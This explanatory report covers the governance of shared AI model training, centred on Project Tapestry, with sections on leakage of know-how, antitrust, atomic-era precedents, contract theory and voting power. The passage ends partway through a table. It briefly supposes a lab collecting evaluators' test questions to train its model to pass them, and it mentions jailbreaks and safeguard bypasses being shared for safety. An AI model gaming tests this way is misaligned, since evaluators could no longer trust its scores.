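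About 30 researchers and technical leaders met in Paris on 7 and 8 May to plan Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes the plan as "N+1". The whole consortium trains one base model, the "1", and partners adapt it into the "N" versions for their own languages, laws or industries. Tapestry calls these versions sovereign because each partner owns and controls its own.

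In each training cycle, every partner receives the current base model and trains its copy on its own data and computers for hundreds or thousands of steps. It then sends back the difference between the trained copy and the version it received. A central coordinator combines these updates into a new base model and distributes it. Each partner's data and the adjustments it makes only for its own version never leave its site.

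The method resembles federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Project Tapestry (2026) calls its version "consortium training" and says it isn't a new algorithm. Tapestry is meant for a few large institutions instead of many small participants, and it promises them shared ownership and a voice in the design. In ordinary federated learning, the party that combines the participants' updates makes the design decisions without them. Much of what is new about Tapestry is therefore its governance, which was still unfinished when the partners began training.

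### Who decides which updates enter the base model?

In simplified form, the coordinator calculates

*new base* = *old base* + *a*₁*Δ*₁ + *a*₂*Δ*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*Δ*ₙ

Here *Δ*₁ is the first partner's update and *a*₁ is the weight the coordinator gives it. A weight of zero rejects the update. Whoever sets these weights decides how much each partner can change the shared model.

Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration program from May 2026, applies two rules at this step. A quality floor excludes poor updates, and a cap limits how much any one partner can influence the result. The developers explicitly don't claim that the program provides governance for a real project, but it is useful for showing where people would have to make choices.

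If the coordinator weights three partners by how much training each has done, they might have 70%, 20% and 10% of the influence. A 40% cap would reduce the largest partner's share to 40%, and the other two would split the remaining 60% in the same proportions, getting 40% and 20%. The largest partner would lose its majority, but it would have less reason to do training that won't count. A cap is also easy to evade. If one country's two laboratories join as separate partners and want the same things, they could have 80% between them.

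The choice of test for the quality floor can be a political choice about whom the model is for, even if the coordinator applies the test scrupulously. For example, an update might raise the model's Vietnamese score from 60 to 70 but lower its English score from 80 to 78. If the two languages count equally, the average rises from 70 to 74 and the update passes. If English counts for 90% of the average, it falls from 78 to 77.2 and the update fails.

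At the workshop, Dean Wampler of IBM and the AI Alliance suggested borrowing review rights from open-source software, where trusted maintainers decide which changes to accept. For example, anyone can propose a change to PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, but its maintainers form a hierarchy. Module maintainers look after parts of the library, core maintainers oversee them, and a lead core maintainer makes any decision that nobody else has settled.

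Reviewers can learn almost nothing from reading an update to a large model, which may consist of billions of numbers. Unlike software reviewers, who can read a change before accepting it, they have to test how the merged model behaves. This gives real authority to the people who run the tests, even if a board of partners has the formal right to overrule them.

Wampler also discussed keeping a history of contributions so that maintainers could roll back individual updates. This is easy right after a merge, because the coordinator can return to the previous version and leave out the bad update. It's much harder five rounds later. By then, all the partners have trained on a base model that contained the update, so subtracting it would leave five rounds of changes made for a different model. The cleanest solution is to go back and repeat the five rounds, but every partner would have to redo its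 training. Partners who weren't responsible for the bad update might then prefer to keep it.

Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* assigns responsibilities to different teams. One handles training and merges updates, another sets the evidence that a model needs before release, and a third works out decision rights and limits on capture. Control would be split if the teams could refuse each other's requests, but the AI Alliance called the teams provisional in June 2026.

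The same month, Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* still listed as open questions who decides how often partners send updates and how to weight contributions without letting someone take over the process.

### Keeping access is different from choosing the direction

Nguyen told the workshop that Tapestry should be safe from capture, meaning that "you can't participate and then have things yanked from you" when somebody changes strategy. He wanted the system's design to guarantee this, because a policy is easier to change. A partner that has the model on its own computers doesn't need anyone's permission to keep running it.

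The licence could protect partners too. A January 2026 version of the AI Alliance's governance rules applies the Apache 2.0 licence to the weights of models that the Alliance manages itself. This licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, and its copyright grant is irrevocable. Contributors still own what they contribute. If Tapestry follows these rules, a partner that quarrels with everyone else can leave with the latest base model and its own version.

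However, none of this determines who directs the model's development. Suppose a partner has spent six months adapting the third version of the base model to medical use. The coordinator then rejects the partner's next two updates and changes the model's internal design for the fourth version. The access rule has worked as intended, since nobody has taken anything from the partner. But the partner must now either redo much of its work on a model it didn't want or keep the old one and fall behind.

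In software, the right to leave also gives users some influence over a project's direction. If maintainers ignore them, users can fork the project by copying the code and developing it separately. A small team may be able to maintain a fork of a software library, but continuing to improve a fork of a frontier model takes so much compute that only partners that are already powerful can credibly threaten to do it. The right to leave still gives other partners valuable protection, but much less influence than a vote would.

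Tapestry's designers have partly recognised this. They asked one work group to make local adaptations portable from one base model to the next, which would make it easier to accept a new version. The demonstration program also describes its limit on each partner's influence as an "anti-capture" rule. The term is confusing because the limit concerns steering, while Nguyen's definition at the workshop concerned access. A consortium could have either rule without the other. For example, a dominant partner could make every decision about a model that all members are free to keep, or the members could vote on a model that exists only on one company's servers.

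Tapestry also plans to begin with a model that another developer has released. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* website describes a later move to base models that the consortium owns, once it has enough data, compute and experience. Until then, the outside developer's choices about design and training data will limit the partners, whoever prevails in their internal disputes. The base training work group asks for a starting model that the project can replace, which should reduce this dependence, but replacing it would disrupt every partner's local work.

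Access that nobody can withdraw is also a risk if the base model turns out to be dangerous, because the consortium can fix the next version but can't recall the copies that partners already have. The Alliance's board can approve a different licence when there is a concern about safe use, but it would have to do so before release.

### What the first milestone tested

Tapestry completed its first milestone, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page describes two proofs of concept at four sites, including BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. The sites exchanged weights without moving any training data. BharatGen, a government-backed programme that builds AI models for Indian languages, had agreed in June to help lead the distributed training work, according to the AI Alliance.

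The open question about timing matters more because, in one case, halving the number of merges while holding total training constant made the result about a third worse. But each merge requires partners to send very large files and may make them wait for each other, so a well-connected partner will probably want to merge more often than one with a slow network. Setting the timetable therefore partly means deciding whose hardware the project suits.

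BharatGen's site also had more processors and network capacity than Monash's. It finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Monash, so it gained little from Monash's training, although neither partner had chosen that result. To fix this, the partners would have needed a rule about waiting for the slower site or a way to give Monash more compute, because equal votes would not have solved the problem.

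The milestone also showed that a site can continue training by itself when its partner disconnects. The system never made one site wait for another beyond a fixed limit. This is reassuring for partners worried about depending on others, and it gives some technical support to the promise that members can leave. But a temporary disconnection is a less demanding test than a deliberate exit, because the partners still intended to work together.

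The least encouraging result was that training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. If local training can't yet produce the behaviour a partner wants, owning a local version gives that partner less control than the plan suggests. The Alliance published this failure and made it one of the subjects of its next milestone, scheduled for September to November 2026.

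Milestone Zero didn't really test how the consortium would make difficult decisions, because each training experiment was small and the participants were cooperative. The next milestone is supposed to expand from two sites to many. We still don't know what happens when a coordinator rejects an update that a partner insists is good.

The Alliance says on its project page that partners train with "no single authority over the run", yet its operating model calls for "centralized technical integration". Both can be true if no single authority controls the sites and a central team controls the merge. But every partner has a stake in the merge, so a partner that reads only the first phrase might expect more influence than it will get.

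### Who runs Tapestry now?

Tapestry has added members faster than it has published rules. The project page lists BharatGen, Monash, Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University as participants. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, a trade body for mobile networks, are joining for the next milestone. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) also reports that the Alliance intends to work with Vietnam on a national model.

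The roadmap schedules "initial governance & entity" for September 2026. The AI Alliance's *Blogs* page lists five posts from August to early November, but none of their titles or summaries announces a Tapestry board or charter. The project's code repository has a folder of governance designs, which Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Repo Guide* tells developers to treat as constraints on the software. Starting with these designs is better than adding governance afterwards, but a design document doesn't give any partner a seat or a vote.

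For now, the people with the clearest leadership roles come from the Alliance. After the Paris workshop, Common Crawl described the project as led by the Alliance and LeCun. Anthony Annunziata of IBM chairs the Alliance, and Nguyen sits on its board and runs one of the companies in the consortium. Such overlaps are common in new projects because the founders do most of the work. They become more of a problem when the coordinator has to judge an update from a founder's own company.

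In the meantime, the Alliance's general rules give some idea of who decides what. Two linked non-profits, a charity and a trade association, each have a board that handles finance, legal matters and overall supervision. A steering committee advises on strategy, and project leaders make the daily decisions. For projects that the Alliance runs itself, the rules require decisions to be "community-driven". They give project leaders no guidance on what to do if the community disagrees. The Alliance presents its approach as a way to avoid "rule by committee".

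The rules suit a software project that dissatisfied people can easily leave better than a training run that needs months of expensive compute from several governments. The planned board of major contributors would address this, but only if the Alliance explains what makes a contribution "major". A small country's data might be irreplaceable, while several other partners might be able to supply a much larger contribution of compute. The small country would have much less power if the board measured contributions in processors than if it measured how hard they are to replace.

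### Does any consortium take turns?

The table compares the four main bodies decision by decision. "Not stated" means that the public descriptions discussed above don't settle the point.

| Decision | Frontier Model Forum | BigScience | OpenEuroLLM | Project Tapestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Director, under a board of members | Organisers and working groups | Partners, within the terms of a grant | Alliance's leaders and work groups; a board is planned |
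| Voting rule | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Funding | Members' fees | Public compute grant, plus participants' time | EU grant and other funds | Partners, sponsors and fundraising |
| Compute | Each member keeps its own | French public supercomputer | European public supercomputers | Each partner keeps its own |
| Results | Each member controls its own models | Open weights, with limits on use | Open models, tools and recipes | Shared base; each partner owns its version |
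| Leaving | Three-year minimum commitment | Volunteers could stop at any time | Not stated | Promised, with local models kept |

None of these bodies fits a single model of leadership. The Forum has a neutral administrator, but each member has full control over its own models. Tapestry divides control of local versions in a similar way but centralises control of the shared base. In OpenEuroLLM and BigScience, public authorities that don't do the research make some of the most important decisions because they provide the computers. Describing these bodies with a label such as "consensus" would leave out most of these details, especially when we don't know the voting rules.

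None of them uses rotating leadership as Davis and Eisenhardt define it, either. There seems to be no public example of frontier developers taking turns to control shared research. When companies test one another's models, each chooses its own tests, so they work in parallel rather than taking turns. OpenEuroLLM's co-leaders hold their roles at the same time, and the Forum's director works for all its members. Companies might have undisclosed arrangements, but a long-running joint programme between major laboratories would be hard to hide.

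The simplest explanation for why control doesn't rotate is that frontier companies each train their most valuable models alone, so they haven't shared the kind of work in which it could. The absence of rotation is therefore weak evidence that companies have tried it or found it unsuitable.

Tapestry's design would make rotation fairly easy to try, because every cycle ends with a merge, which is a natural point for a handover. One institution could run the tests and set the weights for a few cycles, then pass those powers to another. The first partner might favour its own language, but it would know that the next one could use the same powers against it.

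Each new coordinator might change the tests and the direction of the base model, forcing the partners to repair their local versions every time. To prevent this, the partners could agree on a core set of tests that no coordinator may change, and let each coordinator add a few of its own. They could try this with a small model first, so that a badly run turn would waste days of computing instead of months.

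## What does secrecy do to shared control?

The leader of a joint project needs to know what the partners can do, but a partner that fully discloses this may strengthen a competitor. If an AI company tells a consortium about a better way to train models, both the project and every rival in the consortium can use it. This unintended passing of valuable know-how to a partner is called knowledge leakage.

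Ophelia's managers kept quiet about their search technology because Lear gave them little reason to speak up. A company protecting a trade secret, however, withholds it even when the leader asks, and letting that company take a turn as leader won't necessarily change this. The risk of sharing a secret also grows with the number of partners. If each partner has an independent 5% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will is 10% with two other partners, 37% with nine and 62% with nineteen.

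Research partners leak some information however careful they are. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list what a company can pick up from a partner: hints about the partner's strategy and which ideas work, a benchmark for its own performance, the names of people worth hiring, written designs and procedures, and practical skills. They consider leakage of the hints, benchmarks and names more or less unavoidable. In AI, a hint may be very valuable because a laboratory can save months of work by learning that a rival has abandoned a method.

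### How secrecy affects each kind of leadership

When laboratories take turns leading, the new leader may inherit work it can't inspect. In a shared training run, one laboratory might choose the data and pass on only the finished weights. If the model later gives strange medical answers, the next leader can't tell whether the data was bad or the training went wrong. The previous leader is still a competitor and may not want to explain. Full records would solve the problem, but they would also show the new leader how the old one works. Close rivals that rotate leadership therefore tend either to hand over work poorly or to give up most of their secrets.

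Under consensus, members may vote without facts that another member is keeping secret. Suppose laboratory C knows from a failed private experiment that a proposed method will waste everyone's money. If decisions must be unanimous, C can block the proposal without giving a reason, but the others can't tell a justified veto from obstruction. If decisions don't have to be unanimous, C has to persuade a chair or a few allies that its objection is serious, which is hard without describing the experiment. A well-informed partner with a lot to hide will therefore probably prefer unanimity.

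A dominant partner can make disclosure a condition of taking part, so most know-how goes to the leader. It can also cite confidentiality to refuse the others access to the training logs. The best-informed partner tends to have real authority, whatever the contract provides, and confidentiality gives it a plausible reason to keep the others less informed. The others should ask exactly what needs protecting. A laboratory may have good reasons to hide how it trained a model, but those reasons rarely justify hiding the model's score on a safety test.

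### Narrowing the project

Oxley and Sampson argue that rivals protect themselves by doing less together. They studied 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and included electronics or telecommunications equipment companies. In 131 of them, the partners shared only research and development. The other 77 also involved joint manufacturing, marketing or both, which expose more of how a company operates.

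Oxley and Sampson assumed that partners based in the same country were closer competitors, and found that these partners were significantly less likely to extend their alliance beyond research. Partners in the same industry were also less likely to do so, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. Alliances with no industry leader were more likely to go beyond research, perhaps because companies that are behind have less to lose.

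Their estimates imply fairly large differences for two companies that are not industry leaders, have average overlap in their technology and want to improve an existing product. If the companies come from different countries and industries, the chance that they will add manufacturing or marketing is about 60%. It falls to 38% if they share a country and to 21% if they also share an industry.

Joint marketing seems to worry rivals most. None of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing and nothing else had partners in the same industry, compared with 15% of the research-only alliances. Having worked together before made no detectable difference to an alliance's scope, which slightly weakens the hope that AI companies will gradually learn to trust each other.

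Fear of leakage is only one possible explanation. Oxley and Sampson observed what companies agreed to do together, not whether any secrets leaked, and a foreign partner may be more useful for marketing because it knows another country's customers. The effect of sharing an industry also stops being statistically significant when they estimate scope jointly with the alliance's legal form. Antitrust may explain more than they allow. They doubt that companies were avoiding antitrust trouble, since American law already protected joint research and production, but that protection doesn't extend to agreements about marketing, where rivals held back most.

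The study is also less reassuring for AI companies than for electronics companies. Electronics companies could limit a joint project to research relatively safely because manufacturing and sales came later. In frontier AI, the research is most of the product, so this limit hides very little. AI companies have to narrow the subject instead, for example to security flaws or tests for dangerous abilities, much as SEMATECH did when it shifted from manufacturing processes to suppliers' equipment.

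The other way to protect know-how is to change the alliance's legal form. In a joint venture, which the partners own together, each partner has a stake in the result and can monitor the others more easily. Oxley and Sampson found that broad alliances were more likely to be joint ventures, and that partners who chose joint ventures were more willing to collaborate broadly. They suggest that partners can limit the risk of losing know-how through either narrow scope or joint ownership.

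Only 28 of their alliances had more than two partners. Li, Eden and colleagues (2012), in *Governance in Multilateral R&D Alliances*, used a much larger sample of 2,423 alliances, 733 of which had three or more partners. Drawing on social exchange theory, they also divided three-partner alliances into chains, in which each member passes something to the next, and nets, in which members contribute to the whole group. Nets were more likely to use joint ownership, though this also depended on the alliance's scope. Alliances lasted longer when their legal form matched what the theory predicted.

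A consortium resembles a chain when one laboratory prepares data, another trains a model and a third tests it. It is closer to a net when three laboratories pool their methods for one training run, and on this evidence those laboratories have more reason than the ones in a chain to set up a jointly owned company. However, how long a research project lasts is a weak sign of its success, and partners who choose a suitable legal form may also be better at managing alliances generally.

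### Working together without showing everything

Partners who want to keep some secrets have several practical options, and each requires them to trust somebody.

| Arrangement | What partners learn | What stays hidden | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work packages | Results, and how the parts fit together | How each partner got its results | Every partner, to report honestly |
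| Restricted model access | How the model responds to their questions | Weights, training data and methods | The host, to provide the right model and not misuse the questions |
| Trusted intermediary | Whatever the intermediary passes on | The evidence behind it | The intermediary, for competence, security and discretion |
| Shared model updates | The combined model, with some clues about the data | The training data itself | The coordinator, and every partner not to send harmful updates |

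The simplest way for partners to protect their secrets is to work on separate packages. Oxley and Sampson cite evidence that research partners can often divide the work so that each reveals little of its practical skill. But if the parts don't work together, nobody can look inside all of them to find the fault. Whoever writes the specification for joining the parts makes many of the project's real choices, even if each partner officially controls its own part.

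With restricted access, a partner can use a model without getting a copy. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, but those models were already public, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Unreleased models would be more useful to test but also more sensitive to share. Secrets can leak in both directions during testing. The tester could train its own model to imitate the answers, and the host could collect the test questions and train its model to pass.

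According to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave members exclusive access to a model called Mythos Preview so that they could look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. This gives members a tool their competitors can't get, though keeping such a model from the public may well be prudent.

An intermediary can examine everyone's evidence and tell the partners only what they need to know, but it can't always hide where a finding came from. If a consortium has three members and the intermediary reports that one member's model failed a test, each of the other two knows its own model passed and can narrow the source to two members. The intermediary also becomes the best-informed party in the consortium, as an outside evaluator with deep access to several laboratories would.

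Sharing updates, as Tapestry plans to, keeps each partner's data at its own site. But an update reflects the data used to produce it, and merging several updates doesn't always hide the individual ones. With two partners, the new base model is the old one plus *a*₁*Δ*₁ + *a*₂*Δ*₂. The first partner knows both base models and its own update, so if it also knows the weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, it can recover *Δ*₂ exactly by subtraction. With ten partners, it can recover only the weighted sum of the other nine updates. Cryptographic methods can stop even the coordinator from reading individual updates. But the coordinator then can't easily test each update before accepting it, so the partners have to choose between more privacy and better protection from bad contributions.

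### What competition law allows

Partners who are willing to share may still worry that sharing is illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the companies had good reasons. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

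The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures this more lenient treatment, and companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But Felstead notes that the Act doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, or that divide up a market. And because the Act protects companies that make or carry out a contract, informal cooperation may not qualify.

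Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and shared safety models are unlikely to raise serious problems, and that courts would probably uphold most such work. He worries that companies may avoid it anyway because nobody can promise them that courts will uphold it. Private parties can sue even when the government has no objection.

Agreeing to delay a product is legally riskier than sharing a safety finding. Suppose laboratory A discovers a way to get around the safeguards on most models and tells B and C how it works. If each laboratory then decides alone to postpone its next release, they haven't agreed to restrict anything. If the three promise one another that nobody will release a model until all of them have fixed the flaw, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output, even though customers could wait just as long in either case. A should also avoid telling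 the others its new release date, because exchanging commercial plans can help competitors coordinate without an explicit agreement.

An independent auditor may not solve this. Felstead considers a scheme where each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any laboratory's model fails a test. One company's failure would still hold back another's products, though he thinks objective tests could strengthen the case for the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, obeying it wouldn't violate antitrust law. A right to stop work on a model the partners are building together is probably legally safer than a promise to pause their separate models, because it mainly affects the venture's own work. It would look more suspicious if the partners had put most of their competing research into the venture.

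These questions became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

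Antitrust officials seem fairly relaxed about companies sharing technical information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 government statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. But that statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output, and that the 1993 Act offers only partial protection.

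Some lawyers disagree. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers cooperated on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars. The carmakers' agreement made products worse, whereas AI companies would say that theirs makes products safer. But the case shows how legitimate technical cooperation can turn into an illegal agreement between the same people.

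Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress, so a court may soon have to consider whether such coordination violates antitrust law. Until there is a ruling or new official guidance, a consortium's lawyers will probably advise its members to share findings but make release decisions separately.

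### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has chosen the safer kind of cooperation. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all its member companies signed in March 2025. Under it, they can share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or corrupted training data; people trying to steal or manipulate models; and abilities that might cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks or a model's capacity to act on its own.

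These subjects leave out most of what the companies compete over, including prices, release plans and better ways to train a model, unless a method bears directly on one of the three risks. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can stay silent about an embarrassing failure. At launch, only members could take part. The Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, according to the workshop slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency.

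The companies have used the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership. It didn't give the number of reports or describe any that a member had refused to share, so outsiders can't judge how candid the companies are. The Forum has legal safeguards, but in a later issue brief it still wanted clearer protections for companies that share information responsibly (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

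The agreement changes very little about who has control. A company that learns about a dangerous ability in a competitor's model gains no right to inspect the model or delay its release, which is probably why rivals were willing to sign. Members of a consortium would need to reveal much more to make decisions together.

### When a government controls the secrets

Companies can negotiate over their own secrets, but a government may overrule any agreement they reach. The clearest precedent is the wartime partnership between the United States and Britain to build an atomic bomb.

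British scientists had made important early progress on the atomic bomb, but by early 1943 the Americans were running a much larger project and had restricted what they told the British. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored the partnership that August with the Quebec Agreement. Under it, neither country could use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work. Its members could exchange information on the whole project, and scientists working on the same part could share freely with each other. Information about building and running the large plants required special arrangements.

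Britain had a veto over the atomic bomb's use, even though the United States owned nearly all the facilities. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries chose to end it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely ended the atomic cooperation that Roosevelt had promised Britain. Congress strictly limited the sharing of atomic information, even with allies, and most members didn't know about the promise. Britain had no practical way to enforce it because it came from a secret agreement between two leaders, not a Senate-approved treaty. In 1948, Britain also gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use in return for limited technical cooperation. It tested its own bomb in 1952 and resumed close nuclear cooperation with the United States only in 1958.

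Britain kept mostly the knowledge its scientists had gained. Many had worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos, and Congress could not take that knowledge away. They had been given little access to the American plutonium plants, so they knew much less about them and had to work out more for themselves. The wartime rules on access ended up mattering more than the promise of later collaboration.

A consortium of AI laboratories from several countries would face a similar risk. A government could classify part of the research or use export controls to stop a laboratory from sending weights abroad, and the foreign partners' votes wouldn't help. Those partners would be better off if they had a copy of the model and people who knew how to run it. But a government that worries about leakage is likely to object to those protections, so the partners need to find out what it will allow before they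 pay for the training run.

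## How do unequal contributions and high stakes change who controls the work?

Britain had little control over the atomic project partly because the United States owned nearly all the plants. Partners in AI research will often contribute unequally too. One may provide a data centre and another a few specialists. The larger contributor usually expects more control, which seems fair when only the partners' money is at risk. Giving it more control is harder to defend if the project could give one partner a decisive lead or harm people outside the partnership.

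### What partners put in and what they could lose

A partner's contribution is what it brings to the project, such as money, compute, data or staff, and its exposure is what it could lose. Suppose a large AI company supplies half of a consortium's computers and a small non-profit laboratory supplies four experts in safety testing. If the project fails, the company loses some computing time that it can probably do without, while the non-profit may lose nearly all of a year's research. Allocating votes by the dollar value of contributions would give the company far more votes, even though failure would hurt the non-profit more.

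Votes in proportion to contributions still work reasonably well for ordinary financial risk. A partner that funds half of a project bears half the loss if it fails, so it has good reason to spend carefully.

Redistributing votes among the partners may not prevent a bad decision when outsiders bear most of the loss. Suppose skipping a round of safety tests would save the partners $10 million but add a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so skipping the tests is a bad idea overall. But if the partners would never have to pay more than $200 million, perhaps because they would go bankrupt first, their own expected cost is only $2 million. If they split costs and savings in proportion to their contributions, every partner expects to gain, and they might vote unanimously to skip the tests.

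### Why a contract can't settle everything

The partners could try to cover every such choice in a contract in advance, but Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that this is often too expensive. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, whoever owns an asset holds the residual rights over it. If a publisher orders a fixed number of books and later wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

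A consortium's contract might reserve laboratory A's computers for one training run without covering what happens if the run needs an extra month. Laboratory A then decides whether to allow the extra month, even if the members have equal votes on everything the contract does cover.

Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides can bargain once they know which choice matters, and that they then always reach an efficient decision. The owner still gets a better deal, which affects how much each side is willing to invest beforehand. Suppose an extra month of computer time costs laboratory A 10 and is worth 30 to laboratory B, but only if B has already spent 15 preparing data that works on no other machines. If A owns the computers and they split the gain of 20 equally, B receives 10, which is less than it spent. B foresees this and doesn't prepare the data, so they lose a project that would have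 made 5 overall. If B owned the computers, it would keep the whole 20 and go ahead.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's (2017) Nobel lecture, illustrates what economists call the hold-up problem with a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant could avoid hold-up by buying the mine, but the mine's manager would then have less reason to develop better methods, because the new owner could take part of the gain. Transferring all the residual rights from one party to the other has the same drawback, since it protects the recipient's investment but discourages the other party's.

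Owning the equipment also matters less if only certain people can use it. Hart describes a manager who borrows $100 for a project that will yield $120. Halfway through, she threatens to quit. If the project is worthless without her and the two sides have equal bargaining power, she can get her debt reduced to $60, so an investor who expects this won't lend. Similarly, if only a small laboratory's researchers understand a training method, the laboratory could have more influence than its budget suggests.

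The theory's basic model assumes that both sides know the same facts. That is unlikely when only A's engineers can read the training logs, so bargaining may fail as well as investment. Hart also concedes that fully rational partners could, in principle, replace ownership with clever contract terms. He knows of nobody who has used the main proposal for such terms, and concludes that people aren't fully rational.

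Hart's discussion of private prisons is the most relevant to safety. Governments write detailed contracts covering food, health care and education, but struggle to specify the use of force or the quality of guards. A private operator can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, while prisoners and the public bear the consequences. Hart and his co-authors think the case for private operation is weak for maximum-security prisons and stronger for halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and new ideas matter more.

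By the same reasoning, a consortium could let the partner with the best ideas make research choices that the contract doesn't list, but it shouldn't leave unlisted safety choices to a partner that saves money by being careless. A government can renegotiate a prison contract on society's behalf, but many AI consortia would have no one to do this.

### How financing affected control in biotechnology

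Biotechnology alliances give some idea of whether paying for research brings control over it. Typically, a small company does the research and a large drug company pays for it. In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) examined 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995 and counted how many of 25 control rights each contract gave to the company that paid. These included the rights to manage clinical trials, shelve a project and delay publications.

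A 1994 model by Aghion and Tirole predicts that partners will assign control in whatever way makes the final product most valuable, provided the research company has enough money. A research company short of money may have to give up rights that it would have used better than its partner.

Lerner and Merges found that research companies with more money kept more of the rights. In one estimate from their *Supplemental Materials*, a company with almost no shareholders' equity and no related patents gave up about ten of the 25 rights, and each additional $100 million of equity was associated with giving up about one fewer. The relationship is statistically strong, but the whole model explains only about 5% of the variation between contracts, so money was far from the only influence.

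Other findings fit the theory less well. Financing companies tended to get more control of early-stage projects, even though researchers' effort is hardest to specify at that stage and one might expect researchers to need control most. Companies with more patents gave up fewer rights if they were well funded, but more if they were poorly funded. Lerner and Merges say this raises questions about whether partners design alliances to maximise their joint value. Bargaining power seems to explain at least part of the pattern.

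When ALZA, a drug-delivery company, made a deal with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in 1978, it was losing about $2 million a month and had little more than $1 million in the bank. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of its voting rights and the power to block its other alliances. This gave Ciba-Geigy nearly complete formal authority, but it had much less control in practice. ALZA's researchers often went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored them, and in 1981 the frustrated Swiss company agreed to end the alliance.

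ImmuLogic, an allergy drug developer, avoided ALZA's position by going public before it negotiated. It kept many rights, including an equal role in planning American marketing. A small AI laboratory might likewise get better terms by securing its own funding before joining a consortium.

Contracts can also divide control more finely than a single voting share. Only ten of the 300 possible pairs of rights appeared together in at least two-thirds of the contracts that included either one. In a 1992 alliance, for example, the biotechnology company Repligen controlled most of the development of its main drug candidate, while Eli Lilly controlled marketing. Repligen also kept manufacturing in return for a lower royalty. Partners can therefore trade money for a particular right without handing over the whole project.

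Giving control to the partner with more bargaining power can harm the work. In *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, Lerner and Tsai (2000) studied the outcomes of 200 biotechnology agreements from the same years. Agreements signed when outside finance was scarce did significantly worse than other alliances if they gave most of the control to the large company. The partners were also especially likely to renegotiate these agreements if financial markets improved. Companies that sign when money is scarce may be weaker in other ways, but the renegotiations suggest that at least some of them had accepted terms they disliked.

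These alliances had two partners, and drug research differs from AI research. But the basic theory seems to apply in other industries, since Elfenbein and Lerner found in *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999* that more than 100 alliances fitted it. None of this evidence covers projects whose main risk falls on the public.

### Why votes don't measure power

A consortium with more than two partners may give members votes in proportion to what they pay, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did. However, a member with 20% of the votes doesn't necessarily have 20% of the power. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting how often a winning group would lose without that member's vote.

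Suppose partners A, B, C, D and E hold 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes, and a proposal needs 51. A can't win alone but wins with any one of the others, who together have only 50 votes. There are therefore 15 winning groups, each made up of A and at least one other partner. A is decisive in all 15. Each of the others is decisive only when it is A's sole ally, because any larger group would still win without it. A therefore has 15 of the 19 decisive votes, or 79%, and each of the others has one, or 5%, even though B contributes four times as much as E.

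If a proposal needs 67 votes, there are 11 winning groups.

| Winning group | Votes | Whose vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 75 | A, B |
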